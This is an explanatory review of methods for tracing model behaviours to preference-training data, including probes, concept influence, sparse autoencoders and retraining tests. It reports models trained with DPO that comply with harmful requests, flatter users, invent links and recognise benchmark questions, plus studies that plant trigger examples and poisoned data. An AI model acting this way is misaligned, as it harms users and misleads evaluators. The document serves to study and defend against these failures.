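Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a vector of numbers, called activations. Some behaviors correspond to a fairly consistent direction among these vectors. For example, the activations for a refusal tend to differ from those for a compliant answer in much the same way, whatever the wording. Researchers can use such a direction, called a probe, to score text without having to pick one compliant answer to represent all the others. This also takes less computation, because activations require only a forward pass through the model and no gradients.

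### Matching a pair to a change in behavior

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built a scoring method on this idea in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The method starts from prompts that the model answers differently after DPO than before. Take one response from each version of the model, feed both responses to the old version, and average its activations at one layer over the tokens. Write a(x, y) for this average, given prompt x and response y. The difference between the two responses, averaged over n prompts, is the behavior vector:

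b = (1/n) Σ [ a(x_i, y_new) − a(x_i, y_old) ]

Each preference pair gets a vector of the same kind, from its chosen and rejected responses:

d = a(x, y_c) − a(x, y_r)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖), which lies between −1 and 1. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new model's answers differ from the old model's. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score.

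The behavior vector includes everything that changed consistently between the two models, whether or not the researcher cares about it. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and the new model both complies more and writes more, so that b = (4, 3). A pair with a compliant chosen response and a rejected refusal of the same length might have d = (2, 0) and score 0.8. A pair of harmless answers that differ only in length might have d = (0, 5) and still score 0.6. Length is a realistic worry because refusals are usually short.

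### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, which published the checkpoints from before and after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that DPO had made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. When they requested a message spreading false information about a competitor, both checkpoints refused every time. When they added a limit of 50 words, the SFT model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

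This behavior is a more realistic test of attribution methods than most because it arose by accident from a dataset that developers actually used. Most tests use data that researchers deliberately poisoned. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this form from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge them. The target was the rate of harmful responses.

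To build the probe, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 other harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO model gave a harmful answer with the instructions and a harmless one without them, and the SFT model gave harmless answers both times. Only 150 requests passed, and the behavior vector is their average difference in activations.

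They checked the vector by steering, which means adding it to the SFT model's activations while the model writes. This made the model comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction but hardly changed its answers to the same requests without one. The vector therefore captures more than a general willingness to do harm. They also chose the layer by measuring the effect of steering on the same 120 prompts that later served as the target, so the final results may be slightly too favorable.

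The highest-ranked pairs had crude or harmful prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. Not all of these prompts were harmful. One asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. This suggests the ranking depends more on whether the chosen response complies than on how dangerous the request is.

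Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the 378,000 in the full dataset, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%.

They take the second result as a sign that many of these pairs are mislabeled. But the influence formula predicts a larger effect from relabeling than from removal for any pair that pushes the model toward the behavior, whether or not it is mislabeled. The content of the pairs is better evidence of mislabeling, because the label often favors an answer that most developers would not want. GPT-4o produced the labels, using the same recipe as UltraFeedback Binarized.

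The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair in which any of four language models had written either response. Xiao and Aranguri chose these four from the 20 models that wrote the dataset's responses, picking those with the highest share of their chosen responses among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. If the 20 models contributed equally, this would remove over a third of the dataset, so the result is hard to compare with the removal of 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ranking methods, each of which picked out a different set of four models, and the 84% is for the most successful set. That set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

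### Cost and side effects

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. The first was LESS, a gradient-based method, which they adapted to the DPO loss and gave the same 150 requests as a validation set. The second used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference in ratings. The probe did better than both when they removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both at the smallest number of removals they tried. Someone who can remove only a few thousand pairs might therefore prefer the judge or LESS.

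| Method | Cost of scoring the dataset |
|---|---|
| Probe, once built | 12 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| LESS, adapted to DPO | 128 GPU-hours, about $320 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | about $500 in API fees |

The $30 doesn't include building the probe. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. When the same judge was used as the ranking method, it had to score only 756,000. A smaller search might have been enough, and a finished probe can score other datasets cheaply. But for a single investigation, building and using the probe could easily cost more than ranking with the judge.

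The side effects were small. Removing pairs did not noticeably change scores on grade-school mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping labels lowered the mathematics score slightly, and the drop grew with the number of swapped pairs. Both methods made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. The reduction in harmful answers also held for other kinds of formatting instruction, though that check used only ten prompts.

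Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unwanted behaviors without knowing in advance what to look for. They calculated a difference vector for each of many ordinary prompts, compared it with the vectors of a random sample of pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with. The training pairs favored compliance in one of these two groups but refusal in the other, where the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach. The researchers don't claim that this method alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions.

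### Why activations can stand in for gradients

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing activations might predict the effect of training by showing that the comparison follows from the influence formula after some drastic simplifications.

They begin with a change to the target. Ordinary influence scores often pick out examples that merely share words with the test responses. Kowal and colleagues instead choose a direction v that stands for a concept, such as a probe for malicious behavior, and measure how strongly the model's activations point along it:

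f(x) = v · a(x)

This quantity has a gradient, so it can replace the validation loss in the influence formula. If a training example z gets a little more weight, the concept's activation on a test text x changes in proportion to

−∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is Concept Influence, and it costs as much as an ordinary influence function.

The cheaper versions come from splitting each gradient in two. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on text x with respect to the model's parameters, and let q be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on z. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ q, which gives

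score(z) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ q

Now replace the Hessian H with the identity matrix, and then do the same with the product J(x) J(z)ᵀ. All that remains is −v · q. The vector −q is the direction in which training on z pushes the activations. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activations on the training response minus those on the response that the model would have written itself:

score(z) ≈ v · [ a(x_z, y_z) − a(x_z, y_own) ]

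Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already proposed this score as "projection difference" in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response and uses v · a(x_z, y_z). It is faster because the model doesn't have to generate a response, but it can give a high score to an example even when the model would have responded that way anyway and has little to learn from it.

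Kowal and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, but the same steps work for DPO. The DPO gradient contains the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected one's, so the two y_own terms cancel:

score(d) ≈ β σ(−m) · v · [ a(x, y_c) − a(x, y_r) ]

At the start of training, every pair has the same weight σ(−m), so the ranking depends only on the activation difference. Xiao and Aranguri's score is the component of this difference along the behavior vector, divided by the length of the difference. It therefore ranks pairs that differ mainly in the behavior above pairs that differ a lot in many ways.

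The derivation also shows that the method, like gradient similarity, ignores the curvature. The product J(x) J(z)ᵀ describes how a parameter change made for one text affects the activations on another. Setting it to the identity means assuming that what the model learns from one example carries over equally to every prompt. This assumption is most likely to fail when the training texts are very different from the prompts where the behavior appears.

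Experiments by Kowal and colleagues fit this expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that were half benign and half flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. Concept Influence found the examples responsible for this behavior better than ordinary influence functions did in every dataset. The projection methods also beat influence functions on medical advice and extreme opinions, which resemble the test questions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which do not resemble the test questions.

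Speed is the main argument for the simple methods. The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds and projection difference took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The vector filter also gave the best results in a test on real human-written conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data it rated safest scored as well on a conversation benchmark as a model trained on all the data. Its score for malicious behavior was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all the data, so even the full dataset produced little malicious behavior.

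Other researchers have found a similar gap between activations and gradients. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, as a check on their methods before they turned to behaviors that filtering mostly failed to remove. Training on the mixture produced misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and trained again:

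| Method | Misaligned answers after removal |
|---|---|
| Random removal | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.0% |

The judge performed best here, although the probe outperformed it in the OLMo 2 study. One possible reason is that a reader can easily recognize bad financial advice but can't see the link between formatting instructions and compliance in any single pair.

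### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A probe can only find pairs related to a behavior that someone has already noticed. A sparse autoencoder allows a broader search. This small network learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on a separate model's embeddings to find nameable features in preference datasets. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used the activations of the model they were about to train, then trained it to test their predictions.

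They applied the method to Dolci Instruct DPO, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for the instruction-following Olmo 3 models. Their autoencoder had about 65,000 features, which they grouped into 814 clusters of features that tend to occur together.

1. For each pair, calculate how often each feature is active in the chosen response and in the rejected one.
2. Add the two frequencies together and use the sums to sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar content. The sum doesn't depend on which response has which label, so the labels can't influence the grouping.
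3. For each pair and each feature cluster, count the features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. Subtract the number with the opposite pattern and divide by the size of the cluster. The result, u, lies between −1 and 1.
4. Compare the average u inside a group with the average over all other pairs, using Welch's test, a standard test for the difference between two averages:

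z = ( ū_in − ū_out ) / √( s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out )

Here s² is the variance of u and n is the number of pairs, inside or outside the group. The formula compares the group with the other pairs instead of with zero because chosen responses are often longer and so contain more active features of nearly every kind.

The 512 groups and 814 clusters give about 417,000 combinations, and many will look significant by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the data in half and kept only the combinations whose effect had the same sign in both halves. This is a weak filter, since two random signs agree half the time. The ranking is stricter because by default it uses the smaller of the two halves' effects, so a combination must have a large effect in both to come near the top.

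A second version finds the pairs whose prompts contain a given concept and tests which features their chosen responses favor. This matters when the same response can be right or wrong depending on the request. Without the prompts, a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests might look like one that rewards refusing to give ordinary advice.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs with DPO. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The main version's predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in change across feature clusters. The prompt-based version's R² was 0.58. Many of its prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

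The 0.9 is impressive, but it applies to changes in autoencoder features on prompts from the training dataset. It does not mean that the method can predict 90% of a model's new behaviors, or how often any particular behavior will occur on new prompts. Goodfire, where the research took place, sells the method as part of a product called Silico. Its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents the same figure as agreement with "what the model actually learns", a broader claim than the paper's measurement supports.

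Concepts that can be named may also miss much of what distinguishes two responses. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to name 15 dimensions of preference, but these captured only about 6% of the variation among chatbot responses.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, supports the basic idea with a simpler method. It compares activation differences on preference pairs with directions for particular values, such as safety. The comparison predicted how the values of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following Olmo 3 model would change during DPO, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

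### The Dolci safety regression

Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of safety. Their method flagged groups of Dolci pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of the prompts set the request in a story or hypothetical scenario. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026), which created the dataset, wrote that Goodfire had traced part of the loss of safety to such pairs.

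Bhalla and colleagues used an ordinary probe to select pairs for removal. They subtracted the SFT model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a direction for refusal. They then scored both responses in each pair along this direction and removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one.

They also tried reward shaping, which keeps all the pairs but changes the loss. Let s_c and s_r be the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The new loss is

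L = −log σ( m + λ (s_c − s_r) )

with a negative λ. Suppose λ = −2 and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses, so that s_c − s_r = −1.5. The extra term is then 3, and the pair starts training with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the labels were the other way around, the pair would start with a weight of 0.95. Reward shaping therefore weakens the pairs that teach compliance and strengthens those that teach refusal.

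The table gives the average rate of harmful responses across several safety benchmarks. The first three models were trained on Dolci pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs from Tulu 3.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
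| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

DPO made all four models more harmful, though the increase for Olmo 3 7B was small. It also raised the share of harmless requests resembling attempts to trick the model that they answered, from 88–90% to 98–100%. At least some of the increase in harmfulness may therefore come from the models becoming more willing to answer requests in general.

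Removing pairs undid the damage, and the models still answered 93 to 98% of the harmless requests. Their average accuracy on capability benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of ordinary DPO. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but the models answered fewer of the harmless requests, between 80 and 96%. The results for the two smaller models are the best from several settings, so they may somewhat overstate the benefit.

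### Narrow behaviors that remained

The prompt-based version revealed some stranger lessons in Dolci. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B praised users for nonsensical physics questions, invented links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and more often recognized which benchmark a question came from. It also wrote more of a peculiar kind of crude fan fiction, which hardly anyone would have thought to test for. Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove each behavior by filtering pairs, by reward shaping, or both. The best results were modest:

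| Behavior, measured on 100 prompts | Before DPO | After DPO | After the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics question (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Invented links (number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming the source benchmark (rate) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Crude fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it undid about 15% of the increase. The researchers achieved it by removing 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, nearly 4% of the dataset. The model must have learned to produce most of its invented links from something else, perhaps pairs that reward answers for looking authoritative.

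The methods did much better on behaviors that Bhalla and colleagues had planted. In one test, they altered 5% of the examples in both training stages so that the responses repeatedly mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers, and the interventions greatly reduced these mentions. Unlike a planted behavior, which comes from a known set of examples, a natural one can have several sources. For the fan fiction, the researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model already had the tendency before DPO, and that other pairs, perhaps ones that reward fan fiction in general, were enough to strengthen it.

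## Testing an attribution by retraining

An attribution score is a prediction about how the model would turn out if it were trained on different data. A retraining test checks the prediction by changing the data and training again, as Xiao and Aranguri did when they removed 30,000 pairs from the OLMo 2 dataset. A good test has five steps.

1. Choose the target before looking at any scores. This includes the prompts, the number of responses to each and the judge. Keep back some prompts that play no part in computing the scores.
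2. Rank all the training pairs by their scores.
3. Make several versions of the dataset, removing or relabeling a different number of the highest-ranked pairs in each. Do the same with the lowest-ranked pairs.
4. Train on each version with several seeds, starting from the checkpoint where the original run started. The finished model has already learned from the pairs in question, and further training without them may not undo that.
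5. Repeat the third and fourth steps with random groups of the same sizes, drawing a new group for each seed.

The random groups matter because training on less data changes a model no matter which examples are removed. In the test on bad financial advice described above, random deletion lowered the rate of misaligned answers by almost five percentage points, so we can credit the method only with any reduction beyond that.

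A single random group is not enough for comparison, because scores vary between random groups. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples selected from the Tulu 3 instruction data. Three random selections scored 59.4, 60.2 and 60.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The selection by LESS scored 60.0 and took 11 times as much computation. LESS would have looked useful if they had compared it only with the lowest-scoring random selection.

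The number of seeds determines how small an effect the test can detect. If the target varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). Suppose s is 2 percentage points and removing the top-ranked pairs lowers the target by 2 points more than random removal does. With three seeds, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the effect could easily be mistaken for noise. With twelve, it is 0.8 points, and the effect would usually be detectable.

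### Adding examples and swapping labels

Removing a group of examples and retraining tests whether a behavior depends on that group when all the other examples remain. If the others teach the same thing, removal changes little, even if the group could have produced the behavior alone. To test whether the group is sufficient, researchers add it to a dataset that doesn't teach the behavior, or train only on the group.

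Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of test in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They scored the examples with EK-FAC and with gradient similarity, then retrained twelve times on each version of the dataset, using four initializations and three data orders. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

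Training on small subsets produced much larger differences. Models trained on one selected 5% of the bad advice had a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while those trained on another 5% had a rate of only 20%. The top-ranked examples therefore had a strong effect, but the remaining bad advice could largely replace them. Paulo and colleagues also split the ranking into ten equal bins and trained on each separately. Misalignment rose with predicted influence across most of the range, so the scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

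Swapping the labels of preference pairs tests whether the direction of the preference affects the model's behavior. Removing a group of pairs also removes their prompts and shortens training. If the top-ranked pairs are all about weapons, removing them also removes the model's preference training on that topic, and its behavior might change for that reason alone. Swapping keeps every prompt and response and changes only which response the model learns to prefer, so if the behavior reverses, the direction of the preference must matter.

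A large effect from swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't show that the original pairs caused the behavior. The influence formula predicts a larger effect from swapping pairs than from removing them. If a thousand pairs teach the same distinction, swapping one makes it contradict the other 999, which can teach the model something that wasn't in the original dataset. Swapping the same number of random pairs gives a suitable comparison.

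### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test checks one end of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, checks the scores as a whole. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, S_m of the training data, all of the same size, such as half of it. Train a model on each and measure the target T. For each subset, the predicted value is the sum of its members' scores:

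g(S_j) = Σ score(d), summed over every d in S_j

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions g(S_j) and the measurements T(S_j). It equals 1 if the predictions and measurements rank the subsets in the same order, and is near 0 if the two are unrelated. When the target is the model's output on a test example, researchers average the LDS over many test examples.

For example, we might train on two pairs at a time from a set of four with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. If the first two have overlapping effects, training on both changes the model's behavior by less than 7, the sum of their scores.

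| Pairs in the subset | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap makes the top two subsets swap places, which lowers the LDS from 1 to 0.94. Adding up scores assumes that examples don't interact, and a method's LDS falls when that assumption changes the order of the subsets.

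Random training variation also limits the LDS. If the seed causes r times as much variance as the choice of data, even perfect scores can reach a correlation of only about 1/√(1 + r) when each subset is trained once. Vary and colleagues measured an r of 0.19 and 0.39 for two fine-tuning tasks, which gives limits of 0.92 and 0.85. Their image classifiers had an r of 3.43, which gives a limit of 0.48. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be poor in one setting and close to the best possible in another. Averaging several seeds for each subset raises the limit.

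Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to calculate the LDS. DPO on half of the Tulu 3 pairs would take about 5 hours on eight GPUs, so 500 runs would take about 15 weeks. Researchers therefore calculate the LDS mostly for small models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a software library for attribution, compares four methods on 50 test items by retraining GPT-2 400 times.

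The LDS is also a weak test when only a few pairs cause a behavior. If 1,000 pairs produce all of it, a random half of the dataset contains about 500 of them, give or take 16. The behavior therefore varies little between subsets, and differences between training seeds can easily hide that variation. Removing the 1,000 top-ranked pairs is then a much more sensitive test.

### The case against influence functions

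In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on datasets in which they knew, or believed they knew, which examples mattered. They then checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the expected group. The table shows the Llama 2 results for three gradient-based methods and a simple comparison of activations.

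| Expected group | Gradient methods | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 93–95% | 98% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Sentences with the same emotion | 27–33% | 89% |
| Arithmetic problems of the same type | 98–99% | 100% |
| Examples with the same trigger phrase, out of one | 72–73% | 100% |
| Examples with the same trigger phrase, out of five | 26–43% | 100% |

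With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so the gradient methods did worse than chance.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions can perform poorly on large models. They argue that a large model's Hessian has low rank, so adding damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity and the curvature correction disappears. They also say that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged, and that the accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during training while activation similarity stayed accurate. Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and fine-tuning on benign ones both moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the model trained on harmful examples complied with 91% of harmful requests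 and the other with 0.5%.

The objection about convergence is sound, but the other two are weaker. A low-rank curvature matrix still matters along the few directions where it is large, and in the Gauss–Newton version the training gradients lie in those directions. The correction disappears only if the damping is large compared with the curvature there. Two parameter changes of equal length can point in different directions, and the influence formula accounts for this by taking the inner product of the parameter change with the gradient of the target. The objection about parameters still holds to the extent that the target in these calculations is usually the loss on one response rather than the rate of a behavior.

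Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a newer mathematical defense of influence functions. They proved that, under certain assumptions and after long enough training, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. This holds even when the loss is not convex. Preference training often makes only one or two passes over the data, which may not be long enough for the approximation to hold.

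The most serious problem with the 2024 results is that they mostly measure whether a method finds examples of the expected kind, not whether those examples had the largest effect. In one set of experiments, Li, Zhao and colleagues did train on the selected examples, and selecting by activation similarity produced better training data for emotions and grammar, though not for arithmetic. For the harmful examples and trigger phrases, they assumed which examples were responsible instead of testing this by retraining.

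The method that best detects the expected kind of example may not be the best at finding the influential ones. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad and good advice in equal parts and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text. WildGuard separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. (AUC is the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one.) But removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing them by their WildGuard scores. When all the advice was bad, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

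Older doubts about influence functions rest on a different test, in which researchers removed one example, continued training the finished network without it, and correlated the changes in loss with the predicted ones. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that this procedure can itself produce misleading results. They show two networks with the same Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although the predictions match the real changes well in one and poorly in the other. In a digit-recognition network, the test loss jumped during the continued training, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the formula applies. Removing one of 60,000 examples also changes the loss so little that noise can hide the effect.

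Epifano and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a small dataset 50 times and, unlike the original, found no significant decline in the accuracy of influence estimates as the networks grew. On larger datasets, the correlations were still poor for all but the smallest network. Their argument weakens some of the evidence against influence functions but doesn't show that the scores are right. A retraining test avoids the problems with tiny effects and continued training if it removes preference pairs in groups and restarts from the SFT checkpoint.

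Scores should also be reasonably stable before anyone tests them by retraining. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. Paulo and colleagues found that scores were more stable in fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between different seeds of the same model.

### BehaviorTrace

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how a ranking can look successful for the wrong reasons. The study and its software, BehaviorTrace, concern online reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The model writes its own training responses, called rollouts, so removing one early in the run also changes the ones that follow, which doesn't happen with a fixed preference dataset. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this makes it harder even to define the effect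 of an example.

Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Brief supervised fine-tuning on ten examples introduced the association. The model then trained for 1,000 steps with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. During the first 200 steps, half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the responses that received this bonus.

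To check whether these responses caused the behavior, Nautiyal used earlier runs with a similar setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the boosted responses lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect on any seed.

The attribution methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps they identified the boosted responses no better than random choice. Over the whole run, the best method identified them with more than four times the precision of chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat every targeted method on two of three seeds. In GRPO, if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average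 and the group contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with boosted responses tended to have larger gradients.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, precision: best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Whole run, precision: gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Whole run, precision: chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Single responses, AUC: gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
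| Single responses, AUC: gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Part of the problem was that every response in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal therefore had the model write new responses at a checkpoint after 100 steps, computed a separate gradient for each, and tested whether responses with QZXBT ranked above others to the same prompt. But 82 to 93% of the new responses contained QZXBT, so those without it had a low probability under the model, which introduced a new confound. Ranking responses only by fluency, the average log-probability of their tokens, did at least as well as every gradient method.

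The last two rows of the table show the scores after correcting for fluency, where chance is 0.5. Gradient size worked on seed 0, direction worked on seed 1, and both worked on seed 2. Sampling new responses from the same model could change whether a method worked. On seed 1, doing so lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The behavior also varied, appearing on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts under identical settings.

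On all three seeds, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.11 and 0.30, with a target built from places where the model had used the word. When the target came from a reply that Nautiyal had constructed so that it began with QZXBT, the similarities ranged from −0.11 to zero. Averaging over a long response may hide the effect of the few tokens that express a behavior.

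The study used one small model and a behavior that a text search could find. Its explanation of gradient size applies to GRPO and may not carry over to DPO. But its controls are cheap to adapt to preference data:

| Possible problem | Check on preference pairs |
|---|---|
| Gradient size explains the ranking | Rank pairs by gradient length, β σ(−m) ‖g‖, ignoring the target, and remove the same number |
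| Fluency explains the ranking | Rank pairs by how much more probable per token the reference model finds the chosen response, and remove the same number |
| The target can hardly change | Compare the SFT model with the DPO model before setting a threshold for success |
| The validation responses are unrealistic | Build the validation set from responses that the model wrote, with the behavior where it normally occurs |
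| The scores omit relevant parameters | Plant a few known pairs and check that the scores can detect them |
| The result depends on one run | Compute the scores again with another training seed and newly sampled responses |

The gradient-size control is particularly relevant to DPO because the length of a pair's gradient depends on how poorly the model has learned the pair and how long the responses are, whatever their content. If removing the pairs with the largest gradients changes the target as much as removing the top-ranked pairs, comparing pairs with the target has added nothing. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, but that doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In Nautiyal's whole-run test, it gave the same precision as the inner product to three decimal places.

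### What planted examples can show

Many evaluations skip retraining and count how many planted examples a method recovers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who had earlier critiqued influence functions, tested their own method, RepT, this way in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. RepT compares examples by their activations at the end of the prompt and the direction in which training would push the activations at the start of the response. They hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and tested RepT on three models. Nearly all of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 24 to 29% for LESS, the best of the other methods overall.

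RepT did equally well with a trigger word that changed the sentiment of responses, and almost as well with false statements about silver and Canada. In every case, the planted examples had recognizable prompts, such as harmful requests, the trigger word or questions about silver, which gives an advantage to methods that compare prompts. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the examples they found as causes, but they did not retrain the model without them.

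Jiao and colleagues made the task harder by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign conversations, then adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The attribution scores and the activation similarity come from Llama 3.1 8B.

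| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Activation similarity had seemed nearly perfect because it found everything about harm, including the refusals. WildGuard's results hardly changed, and it needs no information about the trained model. Activation similarity's failure to separate out refusals is a serious concern for preference data, because each pair about a harmful request may contain both a refusal and a compliant answer, and the label determines which one the model learns to prefer. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful and retrained, which made the model safer, so an imperfect ranking can still be useful.

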